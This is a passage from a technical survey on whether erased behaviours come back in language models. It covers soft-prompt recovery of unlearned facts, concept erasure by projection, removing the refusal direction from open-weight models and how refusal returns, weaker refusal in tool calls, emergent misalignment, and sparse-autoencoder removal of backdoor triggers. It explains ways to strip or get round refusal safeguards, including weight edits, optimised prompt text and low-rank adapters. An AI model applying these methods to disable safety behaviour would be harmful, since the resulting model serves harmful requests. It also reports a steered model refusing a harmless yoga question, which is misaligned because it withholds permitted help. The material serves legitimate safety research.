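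Baser and colleagues provide stronger evidence of recovery for MEMENTO, the soft prompt that undoes edited facts. Its 80% success rate was measured only on held-out facts. They also searched for a version made of 16 typed tokens, which restored 49.0% of the held-out facts on average. That prompt contains at most 272 bits, far too few to hold the answers. Once someone had found it, anyone could type it into a chat service.

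The comparison with original models is harder to interpret. Baser and colleagues put soft prompts trained on edited models in front of questions to unedited ones. They report that recall improved by 53.9%, a relative gain: a judge model rated 35.8% of answers correct without the prompt and 55.1% with it. Under a stricter rule that the response must begin with the reference answer, the score rose from 21.1% to 50.9%.

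The gap between the two scores fell from 14.7 points to 4.2, so the prompt had taught the models a format, which was to put the answer first. This may also have raised the judge's score, because responses were limited to 32 tokens and a long preamble might have left no room for the answer. Some of the questions were also ambiguous. One model completed "Niboshi was created in" with "the early 1990s", while the reference answer was Japan. Training on the other facts could produce a prompt that leads the model to name a country without supplying the correct one.

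The result therefore reflects both knowledge still hidden in the models and a better prompt for retrieving it. Apart from correct guesses, the held-out answers must still have been stored in the models. But an ordinary text prompt with a few worked examples might have retrieved them too, and Baser and colleagues didn't compare their soft prompts against one. The soft prompts also restored 74 to 83% of the facts in models edited with techniques other than the one used in training. A prompt that reversed one particular edit probably wouldn't transfer so well.

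The edits themselves also seem to have lost much of their effect with the soft prompt. The researchers compared the final internal states of edited and unedited models at the end of each question. The cosine similarity was between 0.66 and 0.80 without a soft prompt, and about 0.99 when both models received the same one. This is suggestive, but a strong prompt could make any two models look more alike by adding a large common component to their activity.

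*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack that can't store the answers in the prompt, because it doesn't optimise anything on them. The attack asks the original question but cuts its text into unusual tokens, for instance by splitting a word that is normally one token. The attacker has to submit token numbers directly, which is easy on a downloaded model. The attack also needs several attempts per fact, so the results still need a check for lucky guesses.

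### The case for counting soft tokens

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, defends soft prompts as a way of measuring what a model can do. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal workings and might add an ability, while a soft prompt can only use what is there. Gradients also come from those workings directly, so a model that hides an ability from ordinary questions would find it hard to hide it from the optimiser. Nordby proposes the number of soft tokens as a measure of how far a model is from a behaviour:

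C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L is the loss of model M on a range of tasks D with n soft tokens, and T is the loss that counts as success. If one token is enough, Nordby considers the behaviour natural to the model.

The results on small models were plausible. Four soft tokens were enough to make a model repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. Chess was much harder. A 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 soft tokens, and even the best model tested struggled to produce legal moves. The soft prompts apparently improved the format of the moves but didn't uncover any ability to play. This negative result is useful because a powerful search that fails is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than its failure to answer a few questions.

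In another experiment, Nordby used soft prompts to try to undo a model's chat training, and also gave soft prompts to the model from before that training. Without soft prompts, the chat model's loss on ordinary text was 0.0245 higher than the earlier model's. When each model had 64 soft tokens, the gap was 0.0087. Nordby was right to compare the two prompted models, because the prompts improved both.

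Nordby disagrees with Chen and colleagues less than their titles suggest. If D is one random string, one soft token is enough to produce it, so Nordby's measure would absurdly count the string as natural to the model. The measure makes sense only when D is broad and the test items are new, and Nordby did measure losses on unseen data. The critique is a good reason not to count soft tokens for one answer at a time, but it doesn't rule out universal prompts.

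The count also depends on how good the search is. Nordby needed 64 soft tokens to make the 410-million-parameter Pythia model repeat a nine-token string with almost no errors. Kuratov and colleagues got the same model to reproduce 96 tokens of text from one vector. The tasks differed, since Nordby's prompt had to interrupt unrelated text and start an endless repetition, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better optimisation would have lowered some of the counts. Nordby says that limited computing power kept most of the searches from finishing.

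### Why recklessness is harder to classify than a fact

Llama 2 had no way of knowing about TOFU's invented authors, so if one universal prompt had produced held-out answers from an unlearned model and none from untouched Llama 2, we could conclude that the facts had survived. We couldn't draw the same conclusion from reckless sports advice, because any capable model can write it. Even the base Qwen model gave dangerous advice when asked for a careless answer.

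Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain that asking whether a model *can* produce something is too weak a test, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability. They propose asking what the model can produce within a fixed budget of sampling, searching and training. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some only after many samples, and some only through a long series of unlikely steps. Training counts as elicitation if it makes a behaviour already reachable within the budget more common, and as creation if it makes a new behaviour reachable.

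By this standard, a vector that makes the sports model reckless would almost certainly count as elicitation, since the base model could already behave that way. But that doesn't settle whether the deletion failed. The vector might be activating the ability to write bad advice, which every such model has, or the habit that the adapter learned under ⟨z⟩. Both count as elicitation, but the developer tried to disable only the habit.

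To tell whether an attack recovered the behaviour, we therefore need to know how much easier the reckless training made the attack. The typed searches by Africa and Holmes allow this comparison because they included the base models. On Gemma, the best sports prompt worked far more often on the model with the deleted token than on the base model, so the training had clearly made a difference. On Qwen's sports model, the attack worked less often than on the base model, so this result is no evidence that the attack recovered the behaviour.

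A soft prompt might be too strong for this comparison. With enough vectors and steps, it could make both models answer recklessly nearly every time, which would hide any difference between them, as happened when Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps. The researchers would need to start with very few vectors and steps and record how quickly each model becomes reckless. Without a system prompt, the models with deleted tokens favour reckless answers less than their base models do. If one of them still becomes reckless sooner than its base model, the attack has probably found something that the reckless training left behind.

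A developer could prepare a clearer test before training by adding an arbitrary detail, such as an invented brand of climbing rope, to only the reckless examples. Someone playing the attacker would then optimise a vector on reckless advice that never mentions the rope. If the model starts recommending that brand, the vector has activated behaviour that training tied to the token, because the name could not have come from the vector or the base model. If the brand doesn't appear, the result is less clear, since the vector might have recovered only part of that behaviour.

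## What does projecting out a direction remove?

If the developer of the sports model ablates the recklessness direction instead of deleting ⟨z⟩, no trigger can push later layers along that direction. But the ablation removes the equivalent of only one of the roughly 5,000 numbers that describe the model's state at each token position. Whether this also removes the reckless behavior depends on how much that behavior relied on the ablated direction.

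### Finding the direction and subtracting it

Developers usually find a direction by taking a difference in means. They run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on prompts that don't, and average the residual stream over each set at the same layer and token position. If μ is the average with the behaviour and ν the average without it, then

d = μ − ν, and r = d / ‖d‖

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 prompts of each kind. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that controlled the behaviour best while changing little else. They then removed its direction from the stream at every layer and position:

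x′ = x − r(r · x)

Here r · x is how far the state x extends along r, and r(r · x) is the part of x that lies along r. Since r has length one, r · x′ = r · x − r · x = 0, so x′ has no component along r.

With three numbers in place of 5,000, let x = (2, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

r · x = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2

x′ = (2, 1, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

The third coordinate is still 2, because r is zero there. Now suppose reckless answers also raise the third coordinate, so that their average state differs from the sensible average by (3, 4, 2). The projection reduces this gap to (0, 0, 2), and a later layer could still distinguish the two kinds of answer by the third coordinate.

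The projection would have closed the gap completely if the developer had computed r from that same gap, because r would have pointed along (3, 4, 2). Some of the gap can remain when r comes from a different layer, or from prompts that bring out only part of the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues took r from one layer and removed it from every layer, so some of the gap may have remained at the other layers.

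### When zero is the wrong target

Setting the component along r to zero makes sense only if zero is what the model would have there without the behaviour. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero. Suppose the sensible answers average 1.5 along r. The state in the example started at 2, only 0.5 above that average, and the ablation moved it to 1.5 below. The correction is to put the typical value back:

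x″ = x − r(r · x) + r(r · ν)

In the example, this gives (0.8, −0.6, 2) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.7, 0.6, 2), which is much closer to the original state. The formula is called affine because it adds a constant to a linear operation.

Marshall and colleagues found that plain ablation made RWKV, a recurrent language model, output nonsense, while the affine version kept its output coherent. They needed the correction on only one such model, and plain ablation works on many transformers, so the overshoot is often harmless. The correction erases no more than plain ablation does, because each method sets the component along r to a single value for all inputs and leaves everything outside r unchanged.

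### What linear erasure guarantees

A linear classifier gives each state x a score w · x + b, where w and b are fixed numbers learned from examples. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class of that concept has the same average state.

Half of the proof follows from convexity. Classifiers learn by minimising a loss, and the usual losses are convex, so the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average. A linear classifier's average score for a class is w · (class mean) + b. If the classes have the same mean, they also have the same average score, so the classifier can do no better than one that gives every example that score.

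Projecting out the difference in means makes the averages equal, since d − r(r · d) = 0. Plain ablation therefore already gives the guarantee, but only for the layer, token position and data that supplied d. LEACE gives the same guarantee with the smallest possible average change to the states. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d · [dᵀC⁻¹(x − m)] / [dᵀC⁻¹d]

where m is the average of all the states and C is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE still moves each state along d. To decide how far, it gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot anyway. If all coordinates vary equally and independently, the formula becomes x − r(r · (x − m)), which is affine ablation with the overall average as the baseline.

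LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession from the same representations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee weakens on data not used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four vision models' representations of face photographs. A classifier's score was how often it ranked a random photo with the erased attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new photos they averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the vision model, a small leak. Small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90 on the same erased representations.

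Averages that are equal over all the data can still differ within groups. He and colleagues took representations of chest X-rays and erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. An attacker who knew whether each patient had a collapsed lung could still detect the tube, with a score of 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis. A linear attacker scored 0.61. Part of this leak is unavoidable. He and colleagues proved that no eraser can equalise the averages both overall and within each group if the erased attribute is correlated with something the representation must keep linearly readable.

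Suppose most of the developer's reckless examples are about climbing and most of the sensible ones are about swimming. If an erasure gives the reckless and sensible examples the same average activation overall, a linear probe could still detect recklessness within at least one sport, because the model must still distinguish climbing from swimming.

### What survives outside the direction

Researchers found these limits earlier in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The vectors contained gender stereotypes, and a popular remedy was to project out a gender direction computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and grouped their vectors into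 two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the projection. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

Gonen and Goldberg explain that the projection barely changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". This corresponds to the signal also being in the third coordinate of the worked example.

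An obvious response is to remove more directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated the process on what was left. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten learned directions cut linear accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions based on word pairs left it at 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

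That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the later theorem, which implies that removing one direction is enough to defeat linear classifiers on a two-class concept. The explanation is probably that a classifier's direction can separate the classes well without being the difference between their means, so each round leaves some of that difference behind. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) projected out the difference in means once, which gave about the same linear protection as 35 rounds and disturbed the other relations between words less. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how widely a concept is spread.

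Nonlinear classifiers are much harder to stop from recovering the erased information. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) mapped word vectors to a larger set of nonlinear features, determined by a similarity function called a kernel, and did the projection there. Classifiers that used the same kernel then predicted gender with 49% to 75% accuracy, down from over 99%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 97%, whichever kernel was used for the erasure. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings reached 59%, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%.

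Newer methods erase concepts more thoroughly but have drawbacks. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that a concept became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions, so strong erasure may require removing far more than one direction. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained one neural network to compress each representation into a version z that is statistically independent of the concept c, and a second to reconstruct the original from z and c. They proved that if independence and reconstruction are both perfect, z contains nothing about the concept and everything else about the input. Training isn't guaranteed to achieve either, though their method outperformed earlier ones in practice. It also replaces a single subtraction with an extra network, which someone with the weights could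 bypass.

All these tests measure what a newly trained probe can extract, which may not be information the model uses. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it at layer 11 harmed the model's word predictions most, although linear classifiers read parts of speech best from earlier layers. A behaviour can therefore disappear while a probe can detect traces of it. Those traces are still a risk for a developer who publishes the weights, because further training could make later layers use them.

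### Later layers can compensate

If a developer ablates r at only one layer, later layers can recompute the missing signal from the rest of the residual stream and write it along r again. Ablating r at every layer prevents this, but the right direction to remove may differ between layers, and removing it from an early layer changes the states in all the later ones. Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model may therefore fail when used together. Belrose and colleagues instead fitted LEACE to the first layer, applied it, fitted the next eraser to the resulting states, and did the same for each later layer.

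Erasing a widely used concept in this way can make a model much worse at predicting text. Removing parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect, so the damage came from losing the concept. The paper reporting this result does not show that the procedure works for something as narrow as reckless sports advice.

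Models can also compensate for damage without any retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 fact-completion prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

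*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect in several model families after removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

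Directional ablation should have this side effect too. In the worked example, x has length 3 and x′ has length √5, or about 2.24. If the model rescales both to length one, the third coordinate rises from 2/3 (about 0.67) to 2/√5 (about 0.89), so the surviving signal becomes about a third stronger relative to the whole vector.

Both experiments removed whole components, so neither shows that a model would repair the loss of a direction. McGrath and colleagues also left open whether later layers replace the missing features or only their effect on the answer. If the developer ablates r at every layer, any repair has to use other directions. A developer who tests only a few prompts could then mistake partial compensation for a failed ablation, or miss the compensation on the prompts where it is strongest.

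### A hook can be left out, and an edit can be trained over

A developer can ablate r with a hook, a piece of code that subtracts the component along r from the model's activations as it runs. If the model is behind an API, the hook is as secure as the company's servers. If the weights are published, the hook offers no protection, because it isn't part of the weights and anyone can run the model without it.

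The alternative is to edit every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input a, the edited matrix produces W′a = Wa − r(r · Wa), which is the original output with its component along r removed. The matrices to edit are the embedding table, the table of position vectors if the model has one, and the output matrices of the attention and feedforward layers. The same edit applies to any constants these layers add and, in the sports model, to the adapter's correction BA. Arditi and colleagues show that editing all of them has exactly the same effect as a hook at every layer and position.

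Erasure should include the embedding table. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that concept-erasure methods have mostly targeted feedforward layers and overlooked what the embeddings contain, which helps explain why retraining brings the concepts back. Across 18 concepts, adding precise embedding edits to existing methods reduced the accuracy regained through retraining by up to 33%. Those edits were more elaborate than projecting out one direction.

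The edit is permanent in that an attacker can't just switch it off, but it is small. It subtracts the matrix r(rᵀW), which is one column multiplied by one row and so has rank one. For a square matrix 5,000 wide, two lists of 5,000 numbers describe the whole change. The edit deletes the information in rᵀW, which is how strongly each input number pushes the output along r. The matrices that read from the stream are unchanged, so later layers would still respond to r if something put it back.

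The direction is also easy to rediscover. Every edited matrix satisfies rᵀW′ = 0, apart from rounding errors, so r is the one direction none of them can write to. An unedited model is very unlikely to have such a direction, so an attacker can find r with standard linear algebra, without any examples of the behaviour. Deleting ⟨z⟩'s embedding row leaves no such mark, so the attacker has to search for a replacement. An attacker who knows r can add it to the stream with their own hook, but this pushes every input by the same amount and doesn't restore the deleted rows. An attacker with a copy from before the edit can recover those rows too, by subtracting one version from the other.

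Without an old copy, the attacker can train the model to write along r again. Suppose one training step uses a matrix input a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. With step size η, the step changes the matrix to

W″ = W′ − η g aᵀ

and its component along r becomes

rᵀW″ = −η (r · g) aᵀ

This is nonzero whenever r · g is nonzero, that is, whenever changing the amount of r in the stream would change the loss. If later layers still produce reckless advice in response to r, and the training examples are reckless, the first step can start to rebuild the connection, and nothing in the edited weights prevents it.

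A hook that stayed on during training would remove whatever the matrices wrote along r, but the person doing the training decides whether to keep the hook. Even with it in place, the model might learn another way to represent the concept, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether it would learn a nonlinear representation.

In principle, a rank-one LoRA, the smallest possible adapter, could undo the edit. Setting B = r and A = rᵀW turns W′ back into W exactly. The attacker already has B from the edited weights, so for a square matrix they only need to learn the 5,000 numbers in A, and other values of A might work just as well.

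## Do behaviours return after their direction is ablated?

Researchers have tested directional ablation most thoroughly on refusal. Refusal is a safeguard, so the attacker, rather than the developer, ablates it, and the developer would want it to return. The experiments still matter for the sports model because they test whether removing one direction is enough to stop a behaviour, and whether the rest of the model can restore it.

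### Removing refusal and restoring it

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the refusal direction ablated, they refused far fewer, and a classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

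Marshall and colleagues, who describe the same experiments, report that putting the vector back after ablation restored refusal. This is reinsertion, as when Africa and Holmes put back the rows for ⟨z⟩. Ablation had only kept the signal from reaching the later layers, which could still turn it into a refusal. Marshall and colleagues used this to control refusal in Llama 3 8B. When they set the component along the direction to its typical level for harmless requests, the model mostly answered harmful requests too. When they set it to the typical level for harmful requests, the model mostly refused harmless ones. The control wasn't perfect, and one explanation they offer is that ablation leaves some information about refusal behind. Replacing the simple projection with LEACE did not help and often made the results worse.

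Refusal can also return without the vector. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from several models' weights, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, with and without their default system prompts.

| Harmful requests fulfilled after the edit | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
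| Qwen, 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt restored most of the protection that the edit had removed from Llama 2. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the families. An attacker who runs the model can leave the system prompt out, so the developer can't rely on it. The result also matters to a developer who ablates an unwanted behaviour, such as recklessness. If a paragraph of instructions can restore refusal without its main direction, an attacker might be able to write a prompt that restores the unwanted behaviour.

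### Several directions for one behaviour

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal. A direction had to pass two tests. Adding more of it had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones alone. They then looked for whole regions of such directions. With perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ, the region is

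r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

This is an n-dimensional cone in which, ideally, every direction controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones contained more directions that worked badly, especially in the smaller models.

Two perpendicular directions can depend on each other, because later layers may compute one from the other. Ablating a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one also weakened the usual one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for refusal directions where ablating any one leaves the strength of the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each new direction suppressed refusal less well than the ones before it, but all did clearly better than random directions. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma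 model, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than ablating the usual direction.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, because if several independent mechanisms could each produce a refusal, ablating a single direction should not prevent it. One possible explanation is that the mechanisms' contributions add up, and the model refuses when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose three mechanisms contribute 3, 2 and 2, and refusal needs a total of 6. Removing any one of them leaves at most 5, so the model no longer refuses. A more blatantly harmful request might produce 6, 4 and 4. Removing the largest leaves 8, so the model still refuses and the attacker has to remove a second mechanism.

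If this is right, the extra directions do not take over when the main one is ablated. But anything that strengthens the remaining contributions could push the total back over the threshold, which would explain what the system prompt did for Llama 2. The independent directions may also be less distinct than they look. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target answers, which they had generated by ablating the usual direction.

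Text added to a prompt can also suppress these other directions. The researchers searched for additions to harmful requests that would suppress one of the independent directions. These additions got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that refusal is not consistently harder to remove from newer models than from their predecessors, and that resistance varies by model family.

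### The model can still recognise harm

A model without its refusal direction may still register that a request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The states at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to make the wrong decision about refusing, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse.

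Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. Pushing a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. If the model represents the request as harmful, it has to answer yes, which is the opposite of how a refusal begins. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no. The refusal direction therefore seems to represent something close to declining, rather than the reason for it.

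Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. That may be why ablating one direction disables refusal on so many subjects. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

Later measurements differ on how separate the two directions are. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *HARC* (2026) found that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found them closely aligned, with similarities at 76 to 97% of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Much of this difference probably comes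 from which tokens were measured. Rodríguez and colleagues measured both directions just before the answer begins, when the model has already turned its assessment into a decision, while the GPT-OSS comparison took the harmfulness direction from the request itself.

If a harmfulness signal survives ablation, a developer who wants refusal back would only have to train the model to reconnect that signal to refusing. The same structure is a risk for a developer who has ablated recklessness from the sports model. The ablated direction may carry the decision to give reckless advice, while information about what reckless advice looks like is stored elsewhere, where later training could reconnect it to the model's output.

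### Refusal breaks sooner in tool calls

Many models now use tools, for example to query a database or send a file. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests in conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 94.1% to 9.6%.

The researchers then ablated the refusal direction gradually, subtracting a growing multiple of each state's component along it. They looked only at requests that a model had refused both in conversation and in tool calls. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke, refusal of tool calls broke at a lower multiple, and refusal in conversation often didn't break until the multiple was large enough to damage the model's ordinary abilities. Rodríguez and colleagues call this only suggestive, since a direction may fit one setting better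 than the other. Optimised text, an attack that doesn't rely on directions, showed the same pattern. With the same search effort, it broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals in tool calls and 25% of those in conversation.

The threshold explanation fits these results fairly well. When the model represented two requests as equally harmful, it was more likely to refuse the one in a conversation, so a smaller drop in represented harm can stop it from refusing a tool call. A developer who ablates an unwanted behaviour therefore can't rely on chat tests alone. The directions for harm in the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, so a direction computed from conversations might miss much of what drives the same behaviour in tool calls.

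### Can training bring refusal back?

Reinserting the vector shows that the later layers still work, but it doesn't show what ordinary safety training would do to a model whose refusal direction has been edited out. The cleanest test would be to train such a model to refuse a few kinds of harmful request and then try it on other kinds. If refusal returned for every kind after a handful of examples, the training would have reconnected an existing mechanism, but if it returned only for the kinds in the training data, the model would be learning refusal anew. The experiments by Arditi, Marshall, Wollschläger and their colleagues don't settle which would happen.

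The nearest evidence comes from defences applied before an attack. Young describes work in which developers fine-tuned a model while randomly ablating its refusal direction. The model learned to refuse without the direction, and attacks that relied on ablation succeeded about 95% less often. Training could probably also restore refusal after the direction has been ablated. The result also suggests that a model can relearn an unwanted behaviour while that behaviour's direction is missing, if it is trained to.

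### Ablating misalignment

Emergent misalignment gives a more direct test because the developer does the ablating. In an experiment described earlier, removing a misalignment direction from a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice stopped most of its bad answers.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the relevant directions before any bad training. Nadaf ran the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. A few directions captured much of this difference across four unrelated subjects.

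Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning on bad advice, an approach known as concept ablation fine-tuning, reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The model also failed to learn the bad advice, which it gave about 90% of the time when fine-tuned without ablation. That would suit the developer of the sports model, as long as the model still learned the history.

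Ablating the same directions *after* fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17–52%). The earlier experiment removed much more, perhaps because it took its direction from the misaligned model rather than the model before training. The two experiments used different questions and judges, so the comparison is rough. Nadaf's result suggests that a direction can be essential for learning a behaviour but account for only part of it afterwards.

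Nadaf also tried to edit the directions out of a misaligned model's weights, then tried three ways of bringing the misalignment back. Nadaf measured misalignment by how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones.

- Adding the directions back to the residual stream raised the preference, starting at the same dose as in the unedited model.
- Searching the edited model for the directions again turned up nearly the same ones, with about 97% of what the search found lying inside the subspace that the edit should have cleared.
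- A prompt similar to those used in inoculation also brought the misalignment back, although Nadaf measured this at only one dose.

The second result is surprising, because editing every matrix that writes to the stream would keep the stream out of the cleared subspace altogether. This edit must have left other paths into the subspace. Another edit subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that lay along the directions. That part was only 0.3% of the change, and removing it made no difference to the misalignment. Nadaf measured only one model, but the results are a good reason to search for a direction again after deleting it.

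Steering away from a direction during fine-tuning can also increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a similar direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensates for the constant push. Projection instead sets the component along the direction to zero, which leaves no push to compensate for. The experiment had only one training run per condition, so the explanation needs more evidence.

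### Training finds another route

Another way to keep a behaviour from forming is to penalise the features that carry it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept 20 features that produced misalignment when strengthened or weakened in the original model, and reduced it when they reversed the change in a misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice with an extra term in the loss:

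L = L_task + λ · E[Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²]

Here z_k is the current strength of feature k, and z_k⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same text. A feature that rises from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.25λ to the loss, while one that drops from 2 to 1.5 adds nothing. For features that weaken as misalignment grows, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Averaged over six subjects, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, and the model still learned the bad advice nearly as well as it did without the penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The penalty gave a better trade-off than Nadaf's projection because it separated the narrow behaviour (giving bad advice) from the broad one (emergent misalignment).

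But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. They froze the layers above the penalised one to test whether those layers had learned to work around it, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activity with the original model's while the model wrote its answers. The signal was therefore still passing through that layer, in a form that the 20 features didn't capture. A new search found further features there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept the misalignment rate lower throughout the longer training.

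This counts as return by fine-tuning, but not clearly as recovery, because the model had never become broadly misaligned under the penalty. Each further pass over the data pushed it towards misalignment, and training created a second route there because the first was blocked. An attacker could do the same to the sports model by fine-tuning it on reckless advice after the developer has ablated the recklessness direction, and we couldn't tell from the result whether the old behaviour had survived the ablation.

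### Removing the features of a backdoor

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied a case much closer to a deleted trigger. The Gaperon models, trained mainly on English and French, contain harmless backdoors. A fixed phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to these phrases, then removed those features during text generation.

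In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing selected features of the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%. For German, it fell from 92% to zero. The starting figures come from a model already running on the autoencoder's approximation of its activity, so the approximation didn't cause the drops.

How well removal worked depended heavily on which features were chosen. Some features in the attention and feedforward layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet removing them barely affected the switch to French. Removing features at the end of the model didn't help at all, and the French rate rose from 71% to 77%. By that point the trigger had already caused the switch, and the features there mostly reflected that the model was writing French. A developer who picks the direction that best predicts a behaviour may therefore ablate an effect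 of the behaviour rather than its cause.

Producing a behaviour was sometimes harder than removing it. Adding a single feature from autoencoders trained on text that included the trigger phrases made up to 95% of clean prompts continue in French, but at most 7% in German. German makes up less than 1% of the model's training text. However, an autoencoder trained without the phrases had a feature that produced German 93% of the time. One direction may therefore be enough to restore a suppressed behaviour, but an attacker might have to try several search methods to find it.

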